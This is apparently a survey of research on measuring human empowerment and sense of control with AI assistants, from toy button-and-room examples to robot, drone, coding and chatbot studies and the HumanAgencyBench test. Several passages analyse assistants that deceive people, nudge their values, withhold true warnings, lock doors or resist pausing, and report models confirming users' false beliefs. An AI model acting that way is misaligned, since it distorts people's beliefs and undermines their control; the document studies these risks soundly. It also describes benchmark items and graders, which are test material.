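| Shuffler that draws a random wiring | 100% | 0 bits |

The last row can mislead the experimenter. With the random wiring, pressing a different button would have led to a different room, but a participant who can't see the wiring can't make use of this. To find out what a participant could achieve on purpose, the experimenter has to repeat each press over many random draws of the wiring and compare how the results are distributed.

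Real participants would notice if the simulator swapped their key presses during a game. A practical alternative, again a proposal, is to restore the saved state after the game and swap the key presses in a copy. The experimenter then has to model what the person would have done next, so the result is most reliable when the copy runs for only a few steps.

### What people feel

People can also report how much control they felt, and their answers may match neither their success nor the control the experimenter calculates. Psychologists call this feeling of control the *sense of agency*. According to the comparator model, a leading account of it, people compare the result they expected from an action with what happened, and feel less in control when they notice a mismatch.

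The next table applies that model to a participant who wants to reach room A, presses button A and expects to arrive there. In the "crossed wires" case, each button in the Opener's building is connected to the wrong room.

| Assistant | Task success | Empowerment | How often the result matches the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | 100% | 2 bits | always |
| Carrier | 100% | 0 bits | always |
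| Shuffler | 25% | 0 bits | a quarter of the time |
| Opener with crossed wires | 0% | 2 bits | never |

If the model is right, this participant should feel fully in control with the Carrier, at least until they want another room. With the crossed wires they should feel powerless, although they could reach any room once they worked out the pattern.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured this feeling with 24 people and a real robot arm. Participants used a joystick to guide the gripper to a can. The arm moved in the direction given by

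α × (robot's command) + (1 − α) × (participant's command).

At α = 0 the participant steered alone, and at α = 1 the robot chose the direction, but the joystick still controlled when and how fast the arm moved. Participants completed trials at five values of α without being told the values, then rated statements such as that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will.

As α rose, all four ratings of agency fell, while performance, measured by how short the gripper's path was, improved. Across all trials, longer paths went with a stronger sense of agency, with a correlation of 0.52. Because α affects both, this correlation doesn't mean that people steer better when they feel less in control. Performance and the sense of agency also didn't always conflict, since some trials with a high α had nearly the shortest possible path and agency ratings above the neutral point.

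Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate this feeling of control while it is working, from the angle between the participant's command and the one the arm carries out. If the participant's command and the robot's own are equally strong and at right angles, that angle is 45° at α = 0.5 and 90° at α = 1. In their data, larger angles went with lower ratings. But if the participant steers straight at the can, the angle is 0° even at α = 1, when the arm would have gone the same way whatever direction they chose. The same is true of the participant who presses A with the Carrier, who would have got the same result from any other choice. The angle may be a reasonable measure of how much control participants feel they have, but it can miss a complete loss of actual control.

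Collier and colleagues also gave participants a dial to set α themselves. The average setting was near 1 in about 20% of the 192 trials, and α was 0 in about 5%. In just over half, the average stayed close to the dial's starting position of 0.5. Participants didn't adjust the dial in two thirds of trials, so it is hard to tell how much the settings reflect the help people wanted rather than acceptance of the default.

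### Two copilots in Lunar Lander

Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander study compared success and felt control among 20 players, who each flew a simulated lander with two copilots. Both copilots received a reward for landing between the flags, but had to infer the flags' location from only the player's last 20 commands. One also received a bonus for the variance in where the lander could end up, the stand-in for empowerment described earlier. Both had trained for 500 games with a simulated pilot and kept learning during play. Nobody told the players how the copilots differed.

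Players rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 17% | 33% | below 0.0001 | |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
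| The copilot increased my performance | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

The correction is needed because the survey had seven such statements, and each added statement makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. Du and colleagues used the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The increase in landings is clear, but the increase in felt control is not statistically significant after the correction. The 1.1-point gap is still large enough to justify a bigger study.

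Even a significant gap would be hard to interpret. Players landed almost twice as often with the bonus, and landing may itself make people feel in control. The study also didn't measure how much control each player had. The bonus depended on where the lander could go, and the player and the copilot both steered it, so a copilot could earn the bonus without making the player's commands matter more. Comments from players suggest that the lander was slower and steadier but that they had less control over its left and right thrusters. Most of them were able to use the added stability.

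The results depended heavily on the bonus's weight. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and settled on 0.001. At that weight, the landing rate of the pilot that makes wrong moves rose from 8.5% to 30.7%, while the pilot that repeats itself did about as well as before. Although the bonus was intended to give the pilot more control, too high a weight tended to make the copilot override the pilot and hover, presumably because a lander can no longer move elsewhere once it is on the ground.

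### Give Me a Choice

In Lunar Lander, the better copilot also got higher ratings for control. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, found the opposite pattern in data from 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant saw ten 40-second videos, each ending in an emergency such as strong wind or a low battery. The screen then listed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose.

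Faas and colleagues randomly assigned people to handle drone emergencies with an AI system that left one, two, four or all six actions selectable and greyed out any others. In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one of the six actions saved the drone, and it was always selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

People with a single selectable action saved the drone more often than any other group and decided faster, but they felt the least autonomous. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did, though their motivation was no lower. The difference in felt autonomy was small and not statistically significant after the first emergency, so a test with only one round would have missed it. By the fifth emergency, people with a single action scored about 0.7 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale.

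Ratings of autonomy were similar whether people had two, four or six actions. Accuracy was also similar across the groups in the main comparison. In a model that tracked rounds separately, however, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two in the first round, though that gap had almost closed by the ninth.

We can compare these ratings with empowerment. A participant could always let the seven seconds run out, which also crashed the drone. The middle column below shows empowerment when the state records which action, if any, the drone carried out. The last column shows it when the state records only whether the drone survived.

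| Selectable actions | Empowerment over what the drone does | Empowerment over whether it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 2.81 bits | 1 bit |

Neither column follows the autonomy ratings, which rose when people had two selectable actions instead of one and then levelled off. The second action made people feel more autonomous even though it always crashed the drone in the first nine rounds, leaving only one correct choice.

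Ratings can be misleading evidence of control. Faas and colleagues point out that a designer could keep people satisfied with pseudo-choices, which have little practical effect. The version of the Carrier that lets people set a clock would be an example. A test needs to establish what the options do as well as how people feel about having them.

Among participants with at least two available actions, each extra point of felt autonomy went with about five percentage points more accuracy. Feeling autonomous may have helped them decide well, but repeatedly saving the drone may also have made them feel more autonomous. The benefit of having only one available action is easier to explain, since the AI system never greyed out the right one. If it had, those participants could not have prevented the crash. Repeating the experiment with an AI system that sometimes makes mistakes would show how much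 the remaining choices protect against those mistakes.

### Fewer options and better results

Restricting people's choices to those an imperfect AI system favors can still improve results if it leaves them some choice. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis et al., 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire. At each step the player put out one burning square on a ten-by-ten map, and the fire then spread at random. An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning square between 0 and 1. The player could select only squares whose score, after a small random boost, was within ε of the best score. At ε = 1 they could select every burning square, and at ε = 0 they could usually select just one.

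The best results came at a margin of around 0.1, where players' average reward was about 30% better than without any restriction and 2.3% better than when the AI agent played alone. The AI agent alone did much better than unrestricted players, so most of the gain came from removing bad moves, and the last few per cent came from letting people choose among the remaining moves.

Heitzig and Potham's model of menus predicts a similar pattern, because people who make mistakes can do better with a shorter list. The fire game adds evidence from real people, but they all had the same goal. A player who cared most about one corner of the forest might have found the squares near it greyed out, and the average reward would not have shown this loss. To detect such a loss, the experimenter could give players different areas to protect and hide the assignments from the AI agent.

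In the game, the AI agent alone and the best human-AI combination differ by only 2.3% in reward, although a person makes a decision at every step in the combination and none when the agent plays alone. An evaluator who looked only at the reward would have little reason to prefer either.

### Control that people have and control that they use

In all of these studies, the experimenter decided how much the assistant could override or restrict. People also hand over control voluntarily, by following advice they could ignore. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured this with the conditional entropy introduced earlier:

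share of the decision left to the person = H(X | Y) / H(X).

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the system's advice. A person who always follows the advice scores 0, because the advice fully predicts their choices. A person whose choices are unrelated to the advice scores 1.

In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle and used its length to decide whether it was an intact item, which tended to be shorter, or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A system also classified each item and showed its answer as a red or green light. Half of the students had an easier version, in which the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped less. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly. Douer and Meyer compared the students' scores with those of an ideal inspector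 who made the best possible use of both the rectangle and the light.

| Student's task | System's accuracy | Ideal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | 87% | 47% | 60% |

In the second row, students with a hard task and a good system had more control in practice than was good for their results. They kept almost four times the ideal share of the decision and did worse than if they had always followed the light.

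Both the ideal and the measured shares depend on how well the person and the system can judge the items. Douer and Meyer also asked students to rate how much they had contributed, and these ratings correlated strongly with the ideal shares across the two experiments. People's sense of their contribution can therefore be fairly accurate when they see the advice and make the final choice themselves. With the Carrier, a participant who always wants A has no such evidence of how much they contributed.

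The students could reject any item, so they always had 1 bit of empowerment over the decision, even when the ideal inspector would have used only 12% of it. The measured share describes how independently they used that power but not how well, since a student who ignored both the rectangle and the light and tossed a coin would score 100%.

### Reporting two results instead of one score

An experimenter who has measured both success and control could add them up, but the ranking would then depend on the weights. For a participant who wants room C, Idle has a success rate of 0% and leaves 1.585 bits of empowerment, while the Shuffler has 25% and 0 bits. If the score is the success rate plus w for each bit, the Shuffler ranks higher when w is below about 0.16, and Idle ranks higher when it is above. If the experimenter reports the two results separately, readers can see that neither assistant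 is better on both. They can also see when a gain on one measure came with a loss on another, as when joint empowerment helped the bystander but reduced the user's task reward.

Yang and colleagues already report task reward and empowerment separately for their simulated people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar separation for AI evaluation in general. They would report three things separately: how well the human-AI team performs, what happens to the human (including their workload, learning and sense of control), and how smoothly the human and AI work together. They would use simulated people for quick early tests and real participants for systems close to release, because current simulations based on language models probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias.

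Evaluations should report felt control separately from satisfaction. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people remotely operated a two-armed robot. The group whose assistance adapted to their emotional state had a better sense of control than the group with fixed assistance, but was slightly less satisfied with the task. The proposed explanation is that the changing assistance was mildly unpredictable while people were getting used to it.

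Some proposed measures of dependence are easier to obtain than empowerment but measure something different. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) divides the AI system's performance alone by the performance of the human and the AI system together, and treats a ratio near 1 as a sign that the AI system dominates. This is sensible for the Carrier and a participant who wants A, since the Carrier would deliver them there without any useful input. But a taxi that could make every trip on its own would also get a ratio of 1 while following a passenger's every instruction, because the ratio depends on what the AI system can do and not on who made the decisions.

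In their framework, the experimenter also takes the AI system away at intervals to test how well people perform alone, which no measurement during assistance can show. Falling scores mean that people are losing the skill, even if the joint results are good. Di Santi and Florida have tried the framework only on simulated agents, and their model assumed the loss of skill. In Lunar Lander, an experimenter could have players fly alone before and after several weeks with a copilot. A player might have plenty of control over the lander while the copilot keeps it steady, but land less often without the copilot than on the first day.

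## When the assistant changes what a person believes or wants

An assistant that talks can narrow what a person does by changing what they believe, even if every door is open. Suppose another assistant in the four-button building, the *Persuader*, opens all four doors as the Opener does, but falsely tells participants that rooms B, C and D are dangerous. Participants used to want each of the four rooms equally often, but they believe the warning and now always press A.

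Each of the four buttons still leads to its own room, so empowerment, which counts every room the participant could reach, is still 2 bits. Effective empowerment, which depends on which buttons people actually press, falls from 2 bits to 0. But it would also be 0 for people who had always wanted A and never heard the warning.

### A false belief or a settled preference

An experimenter needs more than the presses to tell these two groups apart:

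| | Believed the false warning | Always preferred A |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable rooms | 4 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance they expect of reaching C safely by pressing C | 0% | 100% |
| Actual chance | 100% | 100% |
| Press A when nobody has given the warning | 25% | 100% |
| Press A after someone has corrected the warning | 25% | 100% |

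The experimenter can ask participants what they expect and compare their answers with what the simulator would do. The experimenter can also replay the same moment without the warning, or correct the warning and see whether the presses change. The last row assumes that people believe the correction, but real people may not.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* includes a version of the first comparison. For each goal, it calculates both the chance of success the person acts on and the chance they really have. A large gap points to a mistaken belief. Individual power can also show the loss if the model of the human includes that belief. If the warning would keep away someone who wants C, their capability for C is zero. They can attain only the hall and room A, so they have 1 bit, as they would with the Carrier. If the experimenter assumes they would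 press C anyway, they keep 2.32 bits and the deception has no measured effect.

A true warning would change the presses in the same way. If rooms B, C and D were on fire and the assistant told people, they would avoid those rooms and effective empowerment would fall to 0. An assistant trained to prevent that fall would therefore have a reason not to warn them.

Changes in what people want are harder to judge than changes in what they believe. Suppose an assistant says nothing false but praises room A every day until participants like it best. Their expectations are accurate, so there is no error to correct. A replay without the praise would reveal the influence, but it couldn't show that it was wrong, since good teachers also change what their pupils want.

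### Small nudges that add up

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated how repeated suggestions could shift what a person values. They call an assistant *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what the person wants or would approve of. In the simulations, they treat agency as preserved if the options the person has now remain available in the future.

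Their first simulation has no influence on the human at all. The human picks one of four actions at random, 10,000 times, while an assistant watches and estimates what each action is worth. It uses temporal-difference learning, a method that moves an estimate part of the way towards each new result. For a one-step choice like this, the usual update is

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

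Every action pays an average reward of 1, so the assistant has no good reason to prefer any of them. Mitelut and colleagues recorded which action had the highest estimate at each step, and averaged ten runs:

| Chance of a reward | Size of the reward | How often the assistant rated the action best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 18% |

The differences come from luck and the learning rule. When the rare reward of 100 arrives, the estimate for that action jumps by about 10, and the human then must choose the action about 22 more times without a reward before the estimate falls back to 1. A lower learning rate would make these swings smaller. Mitelut and colleagues accept that fixes exist, but argue that some bias nearly always appears, even when the assistant knows exactly what each reward is worth to the human.

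In the second simulation, there is no assistant, and the human's values change. At each step, a random outside influence raises or lowers how much the human values each action. After 10,000 steps, the human still uses all four actions about equally often.

The third simulation adds an assistant. At each step, it suggests the action it estimates is most valuable to the human, and the suggestion makes that action slightly more valuable to them. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influence. Over the run, the human becomes increasingly likely to choose a single action and eventually stops choosing the other three. Their total reward is still higher than without the assistant, presumably because the favoured action has become worth more to them, so an evaluator who measured only reward would recommend this assistant.

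Such a small nudge can matter because random pushes partly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. If each random push lies anywhere between −1 and 1, the pushes typically move a value by about 58 units over 10,000 steps, and a nudge of 0.005 at each step adds 50. Over 100 steps, the figures are about 6 and 0.5, so a short test could easily miss the effect.

Mitelut and colleagues also tried an assistant that knew only the human's starting values and couldn't update them. This slowed the loss of options but didn't prevent it. They then set a hard limit on how far the assistant could shift the value of an option. The human's choices and values stayed more varied, though they call this result trivial. The limit works because it blocks the only way the assistant could influence the human. To use such a limit with real people, a designer would have to measure how far the assistant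 had already changed their values.

The outcome depends heavily on the simulated human never getting bored, resisting a suggestion or returning to old tastes. If 1% of any change in value faded at each step, the nudges could never add up to more than half a unit, while random pushes would typically leave a value about four units from where it began. The four actions also give the same average reward at the start, so giving up three of them doesn't lower the human's expected reward. The simulation shows that a weak but persistent influence can narrow someone's choices if nothing counteracts it. It doesn't show how strongly real assistants influence people, or whether that influence lasts.

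Defenders of intent alignment can object that this assistant was never aligned with the human's intent. Few people who ask for a suggestion also want their tastes changed, and an assistant that understood this would avoid changing them. Mitelut and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that designers need to make preserving agency a separate goal, because people often fail to notice when they are losing control and so won't object. That is a good reason to doubt that an assistant could learn from people's approval alone to protect their agency, but it doesn't show that an assistant that really respected people's intentions would deplete their agency. Mitelut and colleagues also say they would accept a version of intent alignment that included preserving long-term agency, so part of the disagreement is about what "intent" covers.

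The result may also depend on when the human's intentions are measured. At the start of the third simulation, the human values all four actions equally. By the end, they strongly prefer one and would probably approve of an assistant that recommended it. The assistant passes if the experimenter judges it by the human's final intentions, but may fail if the experimenter uses the original ones.

### Beliefs, judgements and actions in real conversations

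*Who's in Charge?* looks for such influence in real use. It defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. By "values" it means lasting principles rather than passing preferences. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might come to believe that the forest is scrubland. They might know it is a forest but be pressured into a judgement that doesn't reflect their values. Or they might submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates their position.

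This definition concerns what happens to a person within their situation, not how many options they have. A participant who knows that the Carrier will take them to A whatever they press has 0 bits of empowerment, but their beliefs are accurate and their values are their own. A participant with the Persuader has 2 bits of empowerment but acts on a false belief.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The ratings mostly describe *potential* for disempowerment, meaning the conversation could plausibly lead to it, because a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had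 happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

The figures below combine the rates published by Anthropic with those in the paper:

| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
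| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and occurred in under 1% of conversations about software.

These rates are approximate. The main rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is an easy test to pass on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". Harm was probably more common than the signs of it suggest, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

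Unlike the participants whom the Persuader misled, these users mostly gave up their judgement voluntarily, according to Anthropic, and Claude went along with it instead of redirecting them. Their beliefs were most often distorted when Claude agreed with something they already suspected, such as that they were being watched, and less often when it invented facts. With value judgements and actions, users usually asked for a verdict or a complete script and accepted what they got. A simulation in which only the assistant introduces false beliefs would miss this pattern.

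User ratings are a poor warning sign, particularly for false beliefs. Users rated conversations more positively than average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. They gave below-average ratings when there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, but researchers often identified those cases from expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

### What a simulation could reproduce

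A simulation could reproduce much of the assistant's side of these conversations. An experimenter can give a simulated user a false belief, a set of values and a decision to make, then check whether the assistant confirms the belief or writes a message that conflicts with those values. HumanAgencyBench, covered in the next section, uses simulated requests to score value manipulation, among other things.

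*Who's in Charge?* includes an artificial test of this kind. The researchers wrote 360 prompts intended to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and picked the best using a preference model, which scores replies for use in training. Picking from more replies didn't clearly change how often the chosen reply was disempowering, so the preference model neither strongly favored nor reliably penalized such replies on these prompts. The automatic grader was noisy and sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

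A simulation can't establish how often people ask for such help, whether they believe the answer, or whether they act on it and later regret it. An experimenter can build assumptions about these things into a simulated user, but needs real conversations to check them. Even real conversations show only part of a person's life. The researchers call for interviews, records covering several conversations, and randomised trials. Trials would especially help show whether an assistant changed people's values or attracted people whose values were already changing.

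### False expectations about other people

An assistant can have a reason to deceive people even when its objective is to increase their power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham warn that such an assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would lead them to act in ways that leave everyone worse off.

Suppose two participants have separate panels with three working doors each. Either can rewire the building to gain a fourth door, but this jams two of the other's. Counting the hall as a goal, each has 2 bits of individual power if neither rewires the building, and 1.58 bits if both do, because each is left with two working doors. The assistant could falsely tell each of them that the other would retaliate. If they believe it, neither rewires the building, both keep 2 bits, and neither discovers that the threat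 was false.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure such manipulation is undesirable, just as they aren't sure about an assistant that refuses to be paused. By the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, both participants would be situationally disempowered because they act on a false belief. Which view seems right depends on whether people's power matters only because it helps them reach their goals, or also includes having a say based on the facts.

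To discourage lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the divergence between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant's model predicts. The penalty would also give the assistant a reason to share its model. However, too small a weight on the penalty would not prevent lying. Suppose each participant puts the chance of retaliation at 90%, while the assistant's model predicts 10%. Relative entropy, a common measure of divergence, is then about 2.54 bits. The lie preserves 0.42 bits of power for each person, so if the assistant simply subtracts the weighted penalty from that gain, the lie still yields a net gain when the weight is below about 0.16.

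The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people, not beliefs about the rooms or about what is worth wanting. It compares people's beliefs with the assistant's model rather than with the facts, so an assistant with a mistaken model would earn more reward by spreading its mistake.

### Would an empowering assistant change someone's values?

People disagree about whether an assistant that maximised a person's long-term empowerment would have a reason to change that person's values. Some argue that it wouldn't, because empowerment doesn't depend on what the person wants, so the assistant would gain nothing by changing their wants. They add that more power helps with almost any long-term aim, and that real empowerment would include power over the assistant. Critics reply that people sometimes want things that reduce their options. For example, someone who is terminally ill may want an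 assisted death where the law allows it, and an assistant that maximised their future options would have a reason to talk them out of it or prevent it.

The first argument is correct for a single moment, but the assistant adds up empowerment over time, and what people want affects which situations they get into. Suppose the participant starts each day in the hall, except that anyone who enters room D stays there for good. D might be a retirement home where the participant has long wanted to live. The Opener is running the building, and we add up one-step empowerment over ten mornings:

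| What the assistant does | Total empowerment |
|---|---|
| Lets the participant move into D on the first day | 2 bits |
| Persuades the participant to stop wanting D | 20 bits |
| Locks door D | 20 bits |

Locking the door doesn't lower this measure, because pressing D now leaves the participant in the hall, which is still a fourth distinct result. Giving the participant power over the assistant wouldn't remove the conflict. A command to unlock D would add a fifth result and 0.32 bits a day, but a participant who wanted D would use the command on the first morning. Some defenders of the approach accept that long-term empowerment can conflict with what people value in the short term, and suggest combining empowerment with what an assistant has learned about people's values.

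Whether the assistant changes the person's mind or locks the door depends on how its designers model people. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the assistant plans as if each person's goals were drawn at random, independently of what it does. It therefore can't expect to gain by changing a goal, but it can still gain by locking D. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have a reason to interfere with people's values, because it could gain up to 2 bits by weakening someone's fixed preference for A.

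Defenders also point out that the assistants trained by Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't try to cancel the effect of anyone's goals. But the simulated participants in those grids couldn't be persuaded to want something else, and one of the assistants did block the corridor to the participant's goal when the horizon was short. A fairer test would let the assistant lock a door and talk to a participant whose wants can change.

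## Testing language-model assistants with simulated users

A test in which the assistant can talk to the participant needs an environment made of text. The state may be a conversation, a program or the files on a computer, and it has too many possible outcomes for an experimenter to fill in the table of probabilities that an exact calculation of empowerment requires. For example, a participant who types ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10⁵⁰ different sequences. Most are nonsense, and many of the others are different wordings of the same thing.

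The simulated user is usually a language model too. It computes a probability for every possible next token, so the experimenter can see how predictable the simulated user is without replaying the same moment thousands of times. But the results depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a person.

Because text environments are so large, researchers either approximate the participant's influence from the probabilities of the text or have another language model grade the assistant's behaviour against a checklist.

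### Stopping where the text becomes hard to predict

Ellis and colleagues approximated influence from probabilities. Their method, Empower, teaches a coding assistant when to stop writing and hand control back to the programmer. It has four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model compute how probable the text after the cut is, given the text before it. Start with one token, then take two, and so on.
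3. Find the longest continuation for which −log₂(probability) stays below a threshold η (eta).
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose a program has reached "for i in", and the model gives these probabilities to what comes next:

| Next piece of text | Its probability | Probability of everything so far | −log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
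| n | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| ): | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| first word inside the loop | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2.56 |
| second word inside the loop | 0.25 | 0.04 | 4.56 |

In the simulated tests, η was 0.32, which allows only continuations with a probability above 80%, so the assistant would finish this line and stop. In the study with real programmers, η was 4, which lowers the threshold to about 6%, so the assistant would write one more word.

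The connection to influence comes from effective empowerment, the mutual information between what programmers actually type and the later text. It can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will type:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far).

The assistant may as well type the next token when it is easy to predict, since typing it would give the programmer little influence. If the token is hard to predict, the programmer may be about to make a decision.

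The two sides of the formula are equal if the later text includes the token itself, as it does in an editor where both parties only add text. Every unpredictable token then counts as influence, whether the programmer is choosing between two algorithms or two variable names. This is the same problem as with the Carrier's clock.

Empower also replaces the average uncertainty with the improbability of the token that the program's author chose. Suppose nine in ten programmers would sort a list in ascending order and one in ten in descending order. The average uncertainty is 0.47 bits, which is above the threshold of 0.32, so the assistant should stop. But if the program in the training data sorts in ascending order, the improbability of that choice is only 0.15 bits, so the assistant learns to suggest ascending order, and the tenth programmer has to notice and reject the suggestion.

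That programmer keeps their influence because they can say no. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that automatically take any action the person would predictably have taken. In the building with four buttons, if nine in ten participants had pressed A, such an agent could take everyone to A without waiting for a press. It would then act like the Carrier for the tenth participant, who would not have pressed A.

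### Results with simulated and real programmers

Empower needs only human-written text, but the training text in these experiments came from a language model. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming-contest questions, each with one attempted solution by Gemma-3-27B-it. The same model played the programmer in the main simulated test, so the assistant had learned to predict the participant it would later help. This makes the repetition with a different simulated programmer useful.

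On 554 new problems, Empower led to more working programs than every alternative Ellis and colleagues tried. The average increase was 192% over an assistant trained on the same programs without this stopping rule. They left the 192% figure out of their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but kept the results with real people.

They also introduced a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. A program that fails its tests scores 0, and one that passes scores

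0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

The score treats writing a token as five times as much work as checking one. For a correct program of 300 tokens, it gives 0.86 if the programmer writes everything, 0.93 if the assistant writes 200 tokens, and 0.97 if the assistant writes the whole program. It measures saved effort well, but it ranks a complete takeover by the assistant highest as long as the program works.

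The study with 18 programmers compared Empower with an untrained version of the same assistant that was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy Empower more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

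| | Empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions, but Empower made fewer, so the average person accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the comparison. The last row is also less favourable to Empower than it looks, because Empower's suggestions were about half as long as the comparison's. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they took from Empower and 16% of what they took from the comparison.

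People in the study liked this assistant better, but the study doesn't show whether that was because it stopped at decisions or because it interrupted less often and wrote less. No one replayed the sessions with different keystrokes to measure how much the programmers' choices affected the final program.

### The agent's influence or the person's

Experimenters can also estimate effective empowerment from records of multi-turn conversations. A language model can turn each message into a list of numbers, from which an estimator can learn how strongly the actions predict what follows. Ellis and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind on web tasks, which found that effective empowerment correlates strongly with task performance.

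That result concerns the language-model agent's influence over its surroundings, not the influence of the person it works for. One can rise while the other falls. If the Carrier could choose any of the four rooms and ignored the buttons, it would have 2 bits of empowerment and the participant would have none.

### Six behaviours on a checklist

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, graded behaviour instead of estimating influence. They define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment. From philosophical and scientific theories of agency they derived six behaviours that a language model could test and grade:

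| Behaviour | What the simulated user writes | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request with crucial information missing | Asking for that information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A decision in which an unusual value conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money | Accepting the user's value | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false claim | Correcting the claim without being asked | 39.6% |
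| Defer important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision, which the user will act on | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A study question and a request for guidance, not the answer | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | Declining and explaining its limits | 33.0% |

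For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages. Each prompt contained instructions, three handwritten examples and one of 78 sentences about a social situation, such as a choice between two job offers. GPT-4.1 then rated the candidates, and Sturgeon and colleagues kept the 2,000 highest-rated. They grouped these into 500 clusters by similarity and used the most central message from each, which gave 3,000 tests across all behaviours.

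Another model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault on the checklist. When a student asks for guidance, for example, a reply loses 7 points for giving a final answer, 5 for giving a method that leaves the student nothing to work out, and 4 for lacking guiding questions. Scores can't fall below zero, so a reply with all three faults scores 0.

Sturgeon and colleagues checked the grading by having 468 people rate 900 of the replies, with about five ratings per reply. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The grader agreed with the average human rating (0.58) more than an individual rater agreed with the average of the others (0.32). But people disagreed a lot, and agreement on checklist ratings doesn't show that the checklist measures agency.

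The 25 tested models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. These companies have since released newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Old scores are a poor guide to new models. In this test, for example, the Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

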